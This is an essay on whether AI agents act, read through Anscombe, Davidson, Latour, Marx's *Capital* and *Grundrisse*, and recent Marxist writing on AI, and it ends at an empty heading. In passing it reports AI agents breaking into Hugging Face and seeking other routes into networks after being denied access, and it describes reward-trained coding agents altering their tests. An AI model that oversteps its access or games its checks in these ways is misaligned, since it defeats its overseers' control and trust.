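# Whether AI systems act: Marxist, actor-network and new-materialist accounts of nonhuman agency

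## What it means to say that a machine acts

In the most general philosophical sense, an *agent* is a being with the capacity to act, and *agency* is the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers and social theorists have long disagreed about whether machines have agency. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies run artificial intelligence (AI) software that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Some of this software has done things its developers had forbidden, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Such cases raise the question of whether the AI system itself acted.

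Someone who says that the software acted may mean only that it caused the damage. Someone who disagrees may mean that software has no intentions, or that the company that ran it ought to pay. Both can be right, because "agency" has at least four meanings, and a thing can have agency in one sense and lack it in the others.

### Four senses of agency

In the thinnest sense, a thing acts if it *makes a difference*, meaning that it changes what happens, whether or not it has aims. Agency of this kind is "virtually everywhere", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts it, because things in a causal relation act on each other. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), the French sociologist Bruno Latour describes a speed bump on a university campus. A sign asking drivers to slow down relies on their concern for the students, and many drivers ignore it. With a speed bump,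 drivers slow down to protect their car's suspension, day and night, with no policeman present. The speed bump makes a difference but has no further kind of agency, since it doesn't move to stop a driver who steers round it over the grass.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that adjusts to obstacles so as to reach an outcome, with or without awareness. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the boiler running longer if somebody opens a window and shuts it off if the sun warms the room. Somebody else chose that temperature, and the thermostat has no reason to prefer it to 15 degrees. Some philosophers require more than this for agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, require that a system regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to a goal of its own, the most basic being to stay in existence. A bacterium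 meets this standard because its metabolism keeps it alive, but a thermostat does not, and they thought no other artificial system did either.

*Intentional action* is doing something for a reason, with a purpose that the actor has formed. Analytic philosophers usually mean this by "action", a usage that owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. On their account, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light intentionally and thereby alert a burglar unintentionally. Both are things you did, because they are one event and you intended it under one of its descriptions. If a machine cannot do anything on purpose, then on this account it cannot do anything by accident either, and events merely happen by means of it.

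It is harder to settle whether a dog acts for a reason than whether a thermostat does. A dog that smells a roast in the neighbour's kitchen will push at the door, and if the door holds it may go round to the window. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires that acting for a reason requires. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff would ascribe such states to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not involve any mental picture of the roast, sometimes explains the behaviour just as well. The dispute is still open, and the same arguments come up over whether computers act for reasons.

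*Accountability* means being the proper party to answer for a deed. If a dog eats a neighbour's roast, the neighbour asks the dog's owner for the money, even if the neighbour is certain that the dog meant to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that most analyses of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose. A dog has little ability to consider consequences, but an essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a trained service dog can bear moral responsibility as one member of a network of moral agents, and that a robot cannot.

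An employee normally has agency in all four senses. A clerk who deletes a file to hide her mistake changes what happens, finds a way past the obstacles, has a reason, and must answer for it. Lilian O'Brien notes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, which helps explain why people fail to distinguish the senses. Even at work, though, someone can have agency in one sense but not another. If a manager falsely tells the clerk that the file is a duplicate, the clerk still deletes it on purpose, but the manager should answer for the loss. When a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, courts in many countries make the employer pay for what the driver did, even if the employer had forbidden speeding.

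### AI agents and training by reward

A *language model* is a program that takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. An *AI agent* is a language model that has a task and tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The model produces a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next command from this longer text. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the next command often takes another route. An AI agent's behaviour is therefore observably goal-directed, and it has far more routes available than a thermostat does.

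Developers do not write these routes down. They first adjust the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, until it predicts a vast body of text well. Then they train it by reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, and a scorer gives each attempt a number. The scorer may be a program that checks the result or another model that imitates human ratings. The training procedure then changes the weights to make the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

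Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. Suppose they score a programming agent by the number of automatic tests its code passes, and in a few attempts the agent alters the tests. Those attempts score well, so the agent will alter tests more often afterwards unless the scorer penalises it. The result can look like a decision to cheat. The score is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model. It differs from the biscuit used to train a dog, because the dog is hungry before the training starts and eats the biscuit, whereas the model consumes nothing.

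When an AI agent does something forbidden, it is unclear whose purpose it is pursuing. The developers chose the training tasks and the scorer, the user wrote the instruction, and perhaps nobody chose the forbidden step. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude in *Transforming Agency* that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it is not produced by its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is not, or not fully, the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. An AI agent that works for hours on a single instruction comes closer to being the source of its exchanges, but the instruction still comes from someone else.

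Their argument depends heavily on the requirement that an agent set its own goals, which is open to doubt. A clerk spends her day on goals that other people set, and nobody denies that she acts. Defenders can reply that she took the job for ends of her own, such as paying the rent, and that a language model has no such ends behind the ones it receives. This reply is strong against a claim of full autonomy but weaker against the more modest claim that an AI agent sometimes does one thing in order to achieve another.

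Philosophers assessing the modest claim disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe them wherever doing so yields successful predictions, and on his view there is no obvious obstacle to machines having them. Realists require that the system have internal states with the right content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from obvious" that artificial systems do. The industry's habit of describing its products as autonomous does not help settle the matter. *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI* (Schreiber 2024) points out that computer scientists use the word for a system that makes decisions by analysing its environment and its own state, while in ethics autonomy also involves self-awareness, responsibility and the ability to reflect on one's own actions.

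### Three positions on machines

*Historical materialism*, Karl Marx's approach, explains society by how people organise production and who controls it. Marx wrote about machinery in his notebooks of 1857–58 and in *Capital* (1867), and Matteo Pasquinelli and others have since applied his approach to AI. Marxists have mostly held that machines do not act, because machines are products of past human labour that capital puts to use. By "act" they mean to act intentionally and be accountable for it, and they readily grant that machines affect the people who work beside them, often brutally.

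Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed *actor-network theory* in the 1980s. Its adherents use *actant* for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action, and describe people and things in the same vocabulary. They start from the thinnest sense of agency, but Latour also revises the thicker ones. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he assigns purposeful action to institutions and denies that it is a property of either objects or humans taken alone. Latour (2005) writes in *Reassembling the social* that the tools people pick up "always modify the goals you had in mind".

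*New materialism* is a looser movement, dating from the 1990s, that attributes agency to matter itself. Its best-known books are Karen Barad's *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007) and Jane Bennett's *Vibrant Matter* (2010). Bennett uses "agency" to mean making a difference and attributes it to groupings of people and things, whereas Barad denies that individual things possess agency and locates it in relations. Neither means that metal or software forms purposes as a clerk does.

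### Which part of the quarrel is about words

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language for describing them. His opening example, from William James, is of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Chalmers proposes testing such cases by barring the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about.

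If a Marxist and an actor-network theorist had to describe the speed bump on Latour's campus without the words "act" and "agent", both would say that the concrete made drivers slow down, that it has no intentions, and that engineers put it there on the authorities' orders. Their argument over whether the speed bump acts is therefore largely verbal, but the choice of word still matters. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts something as torture or terrorism can seriously change its attitude to the deed, and saying that something "did it" has a similar, if milder, effect. When a company announces that its agent broke into a website, the wording directs attention to the agent.

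One remaining disagreement concerns how to tell devices apart. An AI agent that is denied access to part of a computer network may look for another way in, whereas a speed bump cannot do anything like this. Anyone who has to control AI agents needs a description that captures this difference, and it is not clear that any of the three positions supplies one. Actor-network theory counts both as actants because both make a difference, Marxist accounts treat both as past labour, and new materialists find agency in both because they find it in all matter. Some writers have proposed graded scales of agency to deal with this problem, but they still have to show that their theory can draw the distinction without relying on the concept of intentional action used by the philosophers it set out to correct.

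The owners' responsibility is also a substantive question, because money and punishment depend on it. Latour concludes from the example of a gun and a gunman that the various actants must share responsibility for the killing. A Marxist sees this as an excuse for whoever owns and profits from the machine. Schreiber addresses a different worry, that recognising agency in machines diminishes human autonomy. He replies that agency is primarily a matter of participation, not distribution, so attributing some to a machine takes nothing away from people. Someone might give the Marxist the same reply, and it may hold for agency in the sense of making a difference. But it does not hold for compensation, because if a court assigned part of a debt to a program that owns nothing, the victim would not receive that part.

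Owners do not need a theory of nonhuman agency to escape blame. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports, and they concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* argues that where responsibility reduces to the sum of what individual humans did, sharing out the blame may be difficult in practice but raises no problem of principle. It then considers networks in which some of the agents are programs. A Marxist and an actor-network theorist would disagree, whatever terms they used, about whether responsibility still reduces to individual human actions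 in those networks.

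## Marx on machines as past labour and as instruments of capital

### The architect and the bee

Marxists who trace whatever a machine does back to people rely on Marx's account of work in *Capital Volume One* (1867). In chapter 7 he defines labour as a process in which a person starts, directs and controls a change in natural material. He grants that a spider does something like weaving and that a bee builds cells that would put many architects to shame. But even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality".

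Marx reserves the word *labour* for intentional action, in which the worker has a purpose in mind from the start and keeps to it. A spider that mends a torn web shows goal-directed behaviour but does not labour in this sense, however good the web is. Keeping to a purpose takes effort, and Marx adds that the less a worker enjoys a task, the more closely she has to attend to it.

Wage work fits this picture less neatly. A spinner in a cotton mill, like the clerk who works towards other people's goals, still labours in Marx's sense, but engineers and managers do most of the planning that the architect does himself. In chapter 15 Marx writes that modern industry completes the "separation of the intellectual powers of production from the manual labour".

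An AI agent often writes out a plan before it runs its first command, which looks much like the architect's procedure. Dennett and the realists disagree about whether a written plan amounts to having a purpose in mind, and chapter 7 doesn't help to settle the question. Marx presupposes there that labour is "in a form that stamps it as exclusively human". This was reasonable in 1867, when no machine planned anything, but it doesn't show that no machine could.

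For Marx, a tool is something a worker places between herself and her material. He counts stones and tame animals as tools, and in a wider sense workshops and canals. Most tools are products of earlier work, so Marxists call them *dead labour*, as opposed to the *living labour* that people are doing now. Without living labour they go to ruin. Iron rusts, wood rots, and yarn that nobody weaves is wasted cotton. As long as a tool works well, its user hardly thinks about who made it, but a blunt knife, Marx remarks, reminds us of "Mr. A., the cutler".

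### What a machine adds to its product

Marx uses *value* to mean the labour time that a society needs on average to produce a *commodity*, a thing made for sale. Prices can differ from values, but he thought labour time governed them in the long run. A machine has value because people worked to make it. It is also *fixed capital*, a durable means of production that passes its value to products gradually as it wears out.

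Marx writes in chapter 15 of *Capital* that machinery "never adds more value than it loses, on an average, by wear and tear". Suppose a machine costs £10,000 and wears out after stamping 10,000 metal pieces. It adds £1 to the value of each piece. A much more capable machine with the same price and working life also adds £1 to each. If the more capable machine stamps 20,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds only 50p to each, so its greater ability reduces the value it adds per piece. Anything else the machine contributes to production is free, like the action of wind and running water.

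If machines only pass on what they cost, the owner's profit must come from somewhere else. Marx works this out in chapter 7 for a cotton mill. Ten pounds of cotton cost ten shillings, and spinning them wears out two shillings' worth of spindle. Those twelve shillings represent twenty-four hours of past labour, so each hour of labour creates sixpence of value. A spinner takes six hours to turn the cotton into yarn, which adds three shillings of value, and her daily wage is also three shillings. If she stopped then, the owner would have spent fifteen shillings on yarn worth fifteen shillings.

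But the owner has hired her for the day, so she works twelve hours and spins twenty pounds of cotton. He spends twenty shillings on cotton, four on the spindle and three on her wage, twenty-seven in all, and the yarn is worth thirty. The three shillings left over are *surplus value*, the value that workers add beyond the cost of their wages. The yarn's value includes the cotton and the spindle at exactly what the owner paid for them.

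For Marx, a machine changes how much labour each piece takes but creates no value of its own. Mill owners knew that a new machine could make them richer than their rivals, but Marx explains this advantage as temporary. If most firms need an hour's work for each piece and one firm with a new machine needs half an hour, that firm can sell at a little under the usual price and still make extra profit. Once its rivals buy the same machine, the price falls and the extra profit disappears.

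All of this depends on the labour theory of value, which most economists now reject. Even a sympathetic reader, the media theorist Patrique Degen, calls it "a controversial concept in economic theory" in *Mind Control Without Controller* (2025). A critic can ask why labour should be the unit of account. One could do the same accounting in units of energy, trace the energy that went into every product, and conclude that workers merely pass on the energy in their food.

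Marx chooses labour for a social reason, not a physical one. He thinks that people who exchange goods are comparing the work they do for one another, so value expresses a relation between people. Degen defends him against the charge that he treats value as a substance inside the product. On Degen's reading, value exists only in societies that divide up their work by buying and selling, and neither coal nor a spindle takes part in that division as a buyer or seller. Someone who rejects the labour theory can still accept this point, which is the part of Marx's argument that matters most for whether machines act.

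### Fetishism

In chapter 1 of *Capital*, Marx explains why the relation between people that lies behind a price is hard to see. He estimates that the power loom halved the labour needed to weave a given quantity of yarn into cloth. The English hand-loom weavers worked as long as before, but an hour of their weaving was now worth half as much. To a weaver, the cloth itself seems to have lost value, but the loss comes from a change in how other people, most of them strangers to her, do their work.

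Marx calls it *fetishism* when people take a power that comes from relations between people to be a property of things. He borrows the word from religion, where people worship beings of their own invention as if they had independent lives. In a market, he writes, a social relation between people takes on "the fantastic form of a relation between things". The producers' own activity appears to them as "the action of objects, which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them".

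Knowing this does not make the appearance go away. Marx compares his discovery to that of the gases in the air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A weaver who has read *Capital* must still sell her cloth at the new price or go hungry. Degen likewise stresses that fetishism comes from how production works, so enlightenment alone cannot remove it. The power that people attribute to things is therefore real enough to ruin someone, but they are mistaken about where it comes from.

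Not every statement about what a thing does is fetishistic. A power loom weaves faster than a hand loom in any society, but it lowers wages or earns its owner a profit only where some people own looms and others have to work for them. If the weavers owned the loom jointly, it would weave as fast as ever, but it would no longer be a reason to dismiss any of them unless they chose to treat it as one. Marxist critics of Latour would later accuse him of missing this difference between a machine's technical powers and the powers it has only under certain property relations.

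### Where Marx writes as if machines and capital acted

Marx nevertheless describes machines in language that seems to make them the actors. In chapter 15 he calls a system of machines driven by one engine "a mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories", with a "demon power" that breaks out in the whirl of its working parts. In handicrafts the worker makes use of a tool, he writes, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him".

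The gothic imagery describes something workers could observe. One engine drove every loom in the building, so a weaver had to keep up with the engine. Marx says workers needed training from childhood to match their movements to those of an automaton. Because the motion came from the machinery, an owner could replace the people tending it at any time without stopping work. Manufacturers resisting the laws on working hours showed this between 1848 and 1850 by running their mills with relays of workers.

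Marx had gone further in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks of 1857–58, where he describes the machine in terms that would suit an actor-network theorist. In the extract that MR Online (2019) reproduces, the worker merely transmits "the machine's action" to the raw material and guards against interruptions. The machine has the skill and strength that the worker used to have, and "is itself the virtuoso, with a soul of its own". It consumes coal and oil as a worker consumes food.

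In chapter 4 of *Capital*, the apparent actor is value rather than a machine. Marx distinguishes two reasons for trading. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes has finished once she has the clothes. A merchant who spends £100 on cotton and sells it for £110 has the same reason to spend the £110 as he had to spend the £100, so this kind of trade has no natural end. Marx writes it as M–C–M′ (money, commodity, more money) and calls money that moves in this way *capital*. Value passes from the form of money to the form of goods and back, growing as it goes, and Marx calls it "the active factor" in the process, "endowed with a motion of its own".

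In the standard English version of this chapter, value "assumes an automatically active character". In the 2024 translation, which Degen quotes, it becomes an "automatic subject", which is closer to the German. The phrase can easily mislead in a discussion of AI because it sounds like a self-directing machine. Marx uses it for value, which has no physical form, and a merchant with a warehouse and a ledger would be enough to set it in motion.

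### Whose power it is

Marxists reconcile these passages with the architect and the bee by asking where the power comes from. Marx answers this himself for the automatic subject. The movement M–C–M′ needs somebody to buy, hire and sell, and a person who does so only to make more money is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The consciousness and the will belong to a human being. Competition keeps owners to this aim, because a firm that stops reinvesting loses ground to firms that don't. Degen notes that owners may sincerely believe in their products, but they have to act out the logic of accumulation if they want to sell them.

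Degen concludes that the automatic subject is not a "non-human actant" to set beside human actors, because value is "ultimately a product of human agency". This argument is incomplete, since governments are also products of human agency and we still say that they act. The better argument is that people carry out every step of M–C–M′, even though no single person chose its overall direction.

Chapter 15 shows how close that overall direction can come to goal-directed behaviour. When the law limited the working day, English owners speeded up the machines and gave each worker more of them to mind. An MP told the Commons in 1863 that one person now tended three looms alone, where one person with two helpers had formerly tended two. Marx writes that capital, once forbidden to lengthen the working day, tends "to compensate itself, by a systematic heightening of the intensity of labour". When one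 route to profit is blocked, owners across the industry knowingly turn to another. In the vocabulary of the previous section, capital as a whole adjusts to obstacles, and its purposes are those of the people who run it.

Marx's important text on machines is his reading of Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who wrote admiringly about factories. Ure describes the factory first as workers of many kinds skilfully tending a system of machines, and then as "a vast automaton" made up of mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating force. Marx distinguishes the two descriptions. The first fits any large-scale use of machinery, but the second "is characteristic of its use by capital". So the machine does use the worker, but only because the owner has arranged the work that way.

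Marx gives examples of owners deciding whether to use a machine at all. Americans had invented a machine for breaking stones, but the English didn't use it because the labourers who did this work earned so little that the machine would have cost more. In some places women hauled canal boats because they were cheaper than horses. Strikes, by contrast, led owners to adopt machines. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that the engineers' strikes of 1851 had led him to bring in self-acting tools. He cut his workforce from 1,500 to 750 and made a considerably larger profit. Marx thought one could write a history of inventions whose only purpose was to give capital weapons against its workers.

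Marx sympathised with the Luddites, who smashed machinery in the English manufacturing districts in the early nineteenth century, but thought they had attacked the wrong target. It took workers time, he says, "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". A loom that takes a weaver's living does harm her, and he describes the slow ruin of the English hand-loom weavers as the most horrible tragedy in history. But he attributes the harm to capital's use of the loom, so he thinks burning looms will not end it.

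The virtuoso with a soul can be read the same way. Marx locates the "soul" in the mechanical laws that act through the machine. In the longer extract on the website For Work / Against Work, he adds that the science behind these laws does not exist in the worker's mind and affects her "as the power of the machine itself". People discovered the science, engineers built it into the machine, and a firm bought the machine. The worker encounters only the machine, which seems to have powers of its own.

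Marx says in the *Grundrisse* that machinery reshapes the means of labour "into a form adequate to capital", which means that owners' purposes are already present in the design and machines are not neutral tools. A machine designed so that anyone can tend it would still make its operator easy to replace after a workers' cooperative had bought the factory. Chapter 15 places more emphasis on how machines are used, while the *Grundrisse* places more on how they are designed. Marxists applying either text to a new technology have to decide whether use or design accounts for more of the harm.

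Scholars dispute how much the *Grundrisse* can support. In these notes Marx also suggests that as science and machinery take over production, labour time will cease to measure wealth and production for exchange will break down. In *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, Heinrich argues that this rests on a one-sided idea of crisis and on weaknesses in Marx's basic categories at the time, and that Marx overcame both in *Capital*. *Marx against Marx*, an article that compares the notes with chapter 15, treats them as a "strange piece of work" from a period when Marx was still educating himself. These criticisms concern Marx's claims about value and crisis more than his picture of the virtuoso machine, which has a counterpart in the automaton of chapter 15. Still, a phrase from notebooks that Marx never published is weak evidence that he believed machines to be subjects.

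### Creating value and acting

Marxists often claim both that machines create no value and that machines do not act, but the first claim does not entail the second.

Marx calls the horse the worst source of power for a mill, partly because "a horse has a head of his own". It may stop or pull the wrong way, and the miller has to deal with it as a creature that wants things. In his account of value, however, the horse is an instrument of labour like any other. If the miller pays £20 for a horse that works for ten years, it adds £2 a year to the value of the flour, whether it is docile or stubborn. It would add the same amount if it could plan ahead.

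People can act without creating value in Marx's sense. Someone who cooks dinner for her family acts intentionally and produces something useful, but she creates no value because the dinner is not for sale. In the second volume of *Capital*, Marx compares the money that a slaveholder pays for a slave to fixed capital, which is gradually replaced over the slave's working life. Marxists disagree about whether enslaved people on cotton plantations created value, but even those who say they did not would not deny that enslaved people acted, since they ran away, organised revolts and deliberately worked slowly.

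Marx holds that labour is purposive and that value comes from labour. On those premises, a machine that never forms a purpose does not labour and so creates no value. Showing that machines create no value would not prove that they have no purposes, because an activity can fail to create value for reasons unrelated to the performer's mind. The product may not be for sale, or the performer may be somebody else's property.

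So the labour theory of value doesn't help Marxists decide whether OpenAI's agents acted when they broke into Hugging Face. For that they need an account of what it is to have a purpose in mind, as Marx's architect does, and Marx assumed that only people have such purposes. Finding purposes in an AI agent wouldn't refute the theory of value, because the company that runs the agent still owns it, as the miller owned his horse.

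### Could a machine sell its labour power?

In Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff's *Inhuman Power* (2019), Atle Kjøsen considers a machine with the full range of human capacities, which AI researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most Marxists would say such a machine still creates no value, because it is a machine. Kjøsen thinks this mistakes a social position for a biological fact.

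His argument depends on chapter 6 of *Capital*, where Marx says that an employer buys *labour power* rather than labour. Labour power is the capacity to work, which Marx defines as all the mental and physical abilities that a person uses in making useful things of any kind. The words "of any kind" make this capacity general. A power loom can only weave, whereas a person hired to weave can also carry bales, count stock and mend a broken belt. By hypothesis, an AGI has this generality too. Marx's definition does refer to a human being, but in 1867 there was no other candidate.

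Marx also sets two conditions for the sale of labour power. The seller must own it freely and sell it only for a limited time, because someone who sold it permanently would become a slave. The seller must also have no other way to make a living, such as land or a workshop. Neither condition requires the seller to have a biological body. An AGI that a company owns fails the first condition. The company has bought it outright, so it is fixed capital and passes on its price, and the arithmetic of the £10,000 machine applies to it however intelligent it is. An AGI that legally owned itself, had to pay for its own electricity and hired itself out by the hour would be in the same position as a worker. Kjøsen concludes that it could sell its labour power and that its employer could extract surplus value from it.

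It follows that if two identical copies of a program did identical tasks, a copy that owned itself would create value and a copy owned by a company would not. This is odd, but no odder than the rest of Marx's theory, in which a cook creates no value at home but does create it in a restaurant with the same recipe. The example also shows that creating value is separate from acting, since both copies would act in the same way.

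Companies already rent out AI agents by the task or the month. This resembles hiring a worker, but the fee goes to the company. The customer is like the man in chapter 7 of *Capital* who hires a horse for a day, getting the use of the horse and paying its owner. On both Kjøsen's argument and the traditional one, an agent is still fixed capital even if it does a clerk's work for a fee equal to a clerk's wage.

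Some Marxists will object that Marx meant "human" literally, and the phrase "exclusively human" in chapter 7 supports them. Kjøsen can answer that he is extending the theory while keeping the part that treats value as a relation rather than a substance. A more serious difficulty is that workers sell their labour power because they have to eat, and without that pressure the second of Marx's conditions means little. A program with no need to keep running has no reason to look for a job, even if the law lets it keep its wages. Engineers would have to build an AGI that needed to stay in existence and would work to do so. Barandiaran and his colleagues similarly require an agent to have a goal of its own. Kjøsen's machine would then satisfy both the biologically minded philosophers and the economists, but only because its designers had made it depend on wages to survive.

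## How Marxists now describe AI

Kjøsen's self-owning machine is hypothetical. The AI systems that people use belong to companies, and most Marxists who wrote about them in 2025 and 2026 describe them much as Marx described the power loom, as past human work in the hands of capital. Some deny that AI creates value, and others deny that it is intelligent, that it could have aims of its own, or that it could become independent of capital. A reader can accept any of these denials and reject the others. The denial that AI could have aims matters most for intentional action, but these writers spend the least time on it.

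### Books, forum posts and low-paid labelling

Sebastian Wittekindt (2026) gives the simplest account of what AI is in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, written for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation. He starts from a finding of the late 2010s that a model's performance improves steadily if developers exponentially increase its size and its training data. AI companies therefore collected every book, forum post and line of code they could get. In his view, the models owe their abilities to humanity's collective knowledge, which a handful of monopolies took without paying and now sell back to the people who produced it.

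A programmer who spent her evenings in 2012 answering strangers' questions online may have helped to train a model that now does part of her job. The owner of Marx's cotton mill paid for his spindles, and their price became part of the yarn's value. Nobody paid the programmer, so on Marx's accounting her answers seem to add no more value to the product than running water does. Marxists who call this kind of training theft are making a claim about property and justice that does not follow from the labour theory of value alone.

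Companies do pay for some of the work, though badly. John Bellamy Foster, editor of the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, describes it in *The Fetishism of AI* (May 2026). In 2022 OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. For under $2 an hour, they examined and labelled tens of thousands of images and passages of text, including material on child sexual abuse and rape. Foster relies heavily here on Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, whose *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces the industry back to lithium mines and warehouse workers.

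Crawford wrote in 2021 that AI would depend on hidden human work "until there is another way" to build it at scale. That is now only partly true, because developers often have one model rate another's attempts, and nobody types an AI agent's commands for it.

Some Marxists picture AI as a zombie animated by other people's past mental labour, whose thinking only seems to be its own. A contributor to e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* similarly calls language models "layer upon layer of alienated labor". But where an ability came from does not settle who is acting when somebody uses it. A clerk who learnt to read from teachers and her job from colleagues is still the one acting when she deletes a file.

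### The division of labour as a blueprint

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, explains how human work gets into a machine. *The Eye of the Master* (2023) defends his *labour theory of automation*, in which people first divide a job into simple steps and engineers then build a machine that copies the division. His lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025) traces the theory from Adam Smith through Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical computers, to Marx.

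Babbage's main example was a set of mathematical tables. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of logarithms by hand on the model of Smith's division of labour, using the *method of differences*. Squares show how the method works. The first five are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each gap is 2 larger than the one before, so the next gap is 11 and the next square is 36. Someone who can only add could extend this table indefinitely without knowing what a square is. Logarithms need an approximation first, but the rest is also a long series of additions. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the adding, and Pasquinelli concludes that computing began as the automation of divided mental labour.

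Babbage also saw that dividing a job makes it cheaper. Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work at £30 an hour and six hours of unskilled work at £10. One skilled worker doing all of it costs £240, while a skilled and an unskilled worker sharing it cost £120. To divide the job, the employer has to measure each part and decide what skill it needs, so the division of labour is a means of supervision as well as a design for machinery.

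Pasquinelli argues that AI automates the supervision of work. Omodeo, in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, a sympathetic review of Pasquinelli's book, calls this "the automation of the master's supervision". The book's main historical evidence is the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. The first Perceptron machine took in images through a grid of 400 light sensors and learned by trial and error to sort them into two classes. Rosenblatt borrowed his statistics from psychometrics, which psychologists had developed to measure intelligence and mental skills and compare people with a social norm. A foreman does the same type of sorting when he inspects finished pieces and rejects the bad ones.

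Pasquinelli accepts that this work takes intelligence, since he holds that all labour, including manual labour, has a logic of its own. Omodeo mentions the difficulty of automating truck driving as a sign of how much thought the job requires. But Pasquinelli rejects the idea that the intelligence began in the machine or in a laboratory. The abstract of his *Machine Organism Language* presents AI as a mirror of the social order rather than an imitation of biological intelligence.

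The labour theory fits the Difference Engine better than it fits a language model. Nobody divided the writing of a letter into the numerical steps that a model performs, and reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that no worker ever used. Pasquinelli partly answers this by drawing on Romano Alquati, an Italian Marxist who studied the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s. Alquati argued that workers constantly produce information through small judgements and measurements, and that some of it ends up in the firm's archives and methods. Pasquinelli thinks this recorded knowledge prepared the ground for AI. A model could then learn from the written traces of work without copying its steps. This is plausible, but it means that the division of labour determines much less of how the machine works.

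Pasquinelli describes the labour theory as one of four kinds of theory about automation. Standpoint theories hold that workers' resistance drives automation, and metric theories treat automation as a form of measurement. Value theories explain it by the pursuit of profit and usually leave out how the machines work. He wants to combine all four, as he thinks Marx did in *Capital*. All four treat machines as the result of how people work and struggle with one another.

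### The fetishism of AI

Foster applies Marx's idea of fetishism directly to AI, using Crawford's phrase "enchanted determinism". Crawford means that people see AI systems as magical and beyond the known world, but also as able to predict everyday life with certainty. Optimists expect AI to solve every problem, while pessimists fear it as the greatest danger. Crawford calls these views "metaphysical twins" because both treat AI as a brain without a body and overlook who builds it and whom it serves. Foster concludes that people can still decide what becomes of AI, but only through revolutionary struggle.

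His examples include a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The forecast combines two claims. The first is that the software will be able to do tasks such as drafting a contract, which would be equally true if a lawyers' cooperative owned it instead of Microsoft. The second is that firms will use it to replace their lawyers, which depends on who owns the firms and whether the lawyers can resist. Treating this replacement as a property of the software is the fetishism Marx described. The first claim involves no fetishism, and neither does the observation that an AI agent tries another route into a network when one fails, because the agent would do so whoever owned it.

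Foster also quotes Crawford's best-known sentence, that AI "is neither artificial nor intelligent". But she defines AI as a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital. Few people would call an industry intelligent, and her sentence leaves open whether any of its products are. Foster's own wording is less sceptical, since he describes generative AI as "capable of replicating human intelligence".

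Foster is firmer about value. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx quotes Goethe's *Faust*, in which a poisoned rat leaps about a cellar "as if its body were by love possessed". Foster reads the rat as living labour turned into dead labour, a body that moves but cannot directly create value. Like Marx's point about the £10,000 machine, this claim would hold however much the models improved.

Some Marxists reject even the claim that machines cannot create value or be workers. Hughes (2026), in *Free Robot Labour!*, introduces a book by the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly, who calls this claim a dogma. Like Kjøsen, Kelly thinks that more advanced AI agents could produce surplus value. He also predicts that capitalists will have the same incentives as before to turn these agents into "free labor" with the right to sell their work, and that the agents will then become comrades in the struggle against capitalism.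 The incentive is doubtful, because a company that freed its agents would give up everything they earned, even if other firms gained by hiring them.

Like Marx, Foster sometimes lapses into the language he criticises. He writes of "the theft by AI of all past intellectual labor", although it was companies that copied the books. He also expects AI systems to consume themselves like Erysichthon, the king in Ovid who was so hungry that he ate himself. The comparison refers to *model collapse*, which Crawford discusses in her recent work. When developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, the models can deteriorate, with errors building up from one generation to the next and the output becoming more uniform.

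This had not happened by the autumn of 2026. Developers can select their data, and reinforcement learning needs less fresh human writing because a program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid. Foster sets no date, so his prediction cannot yet be refuted, but the models have improved since Crawford lectured on the subject in November 2025.

### Out of control, but still owned

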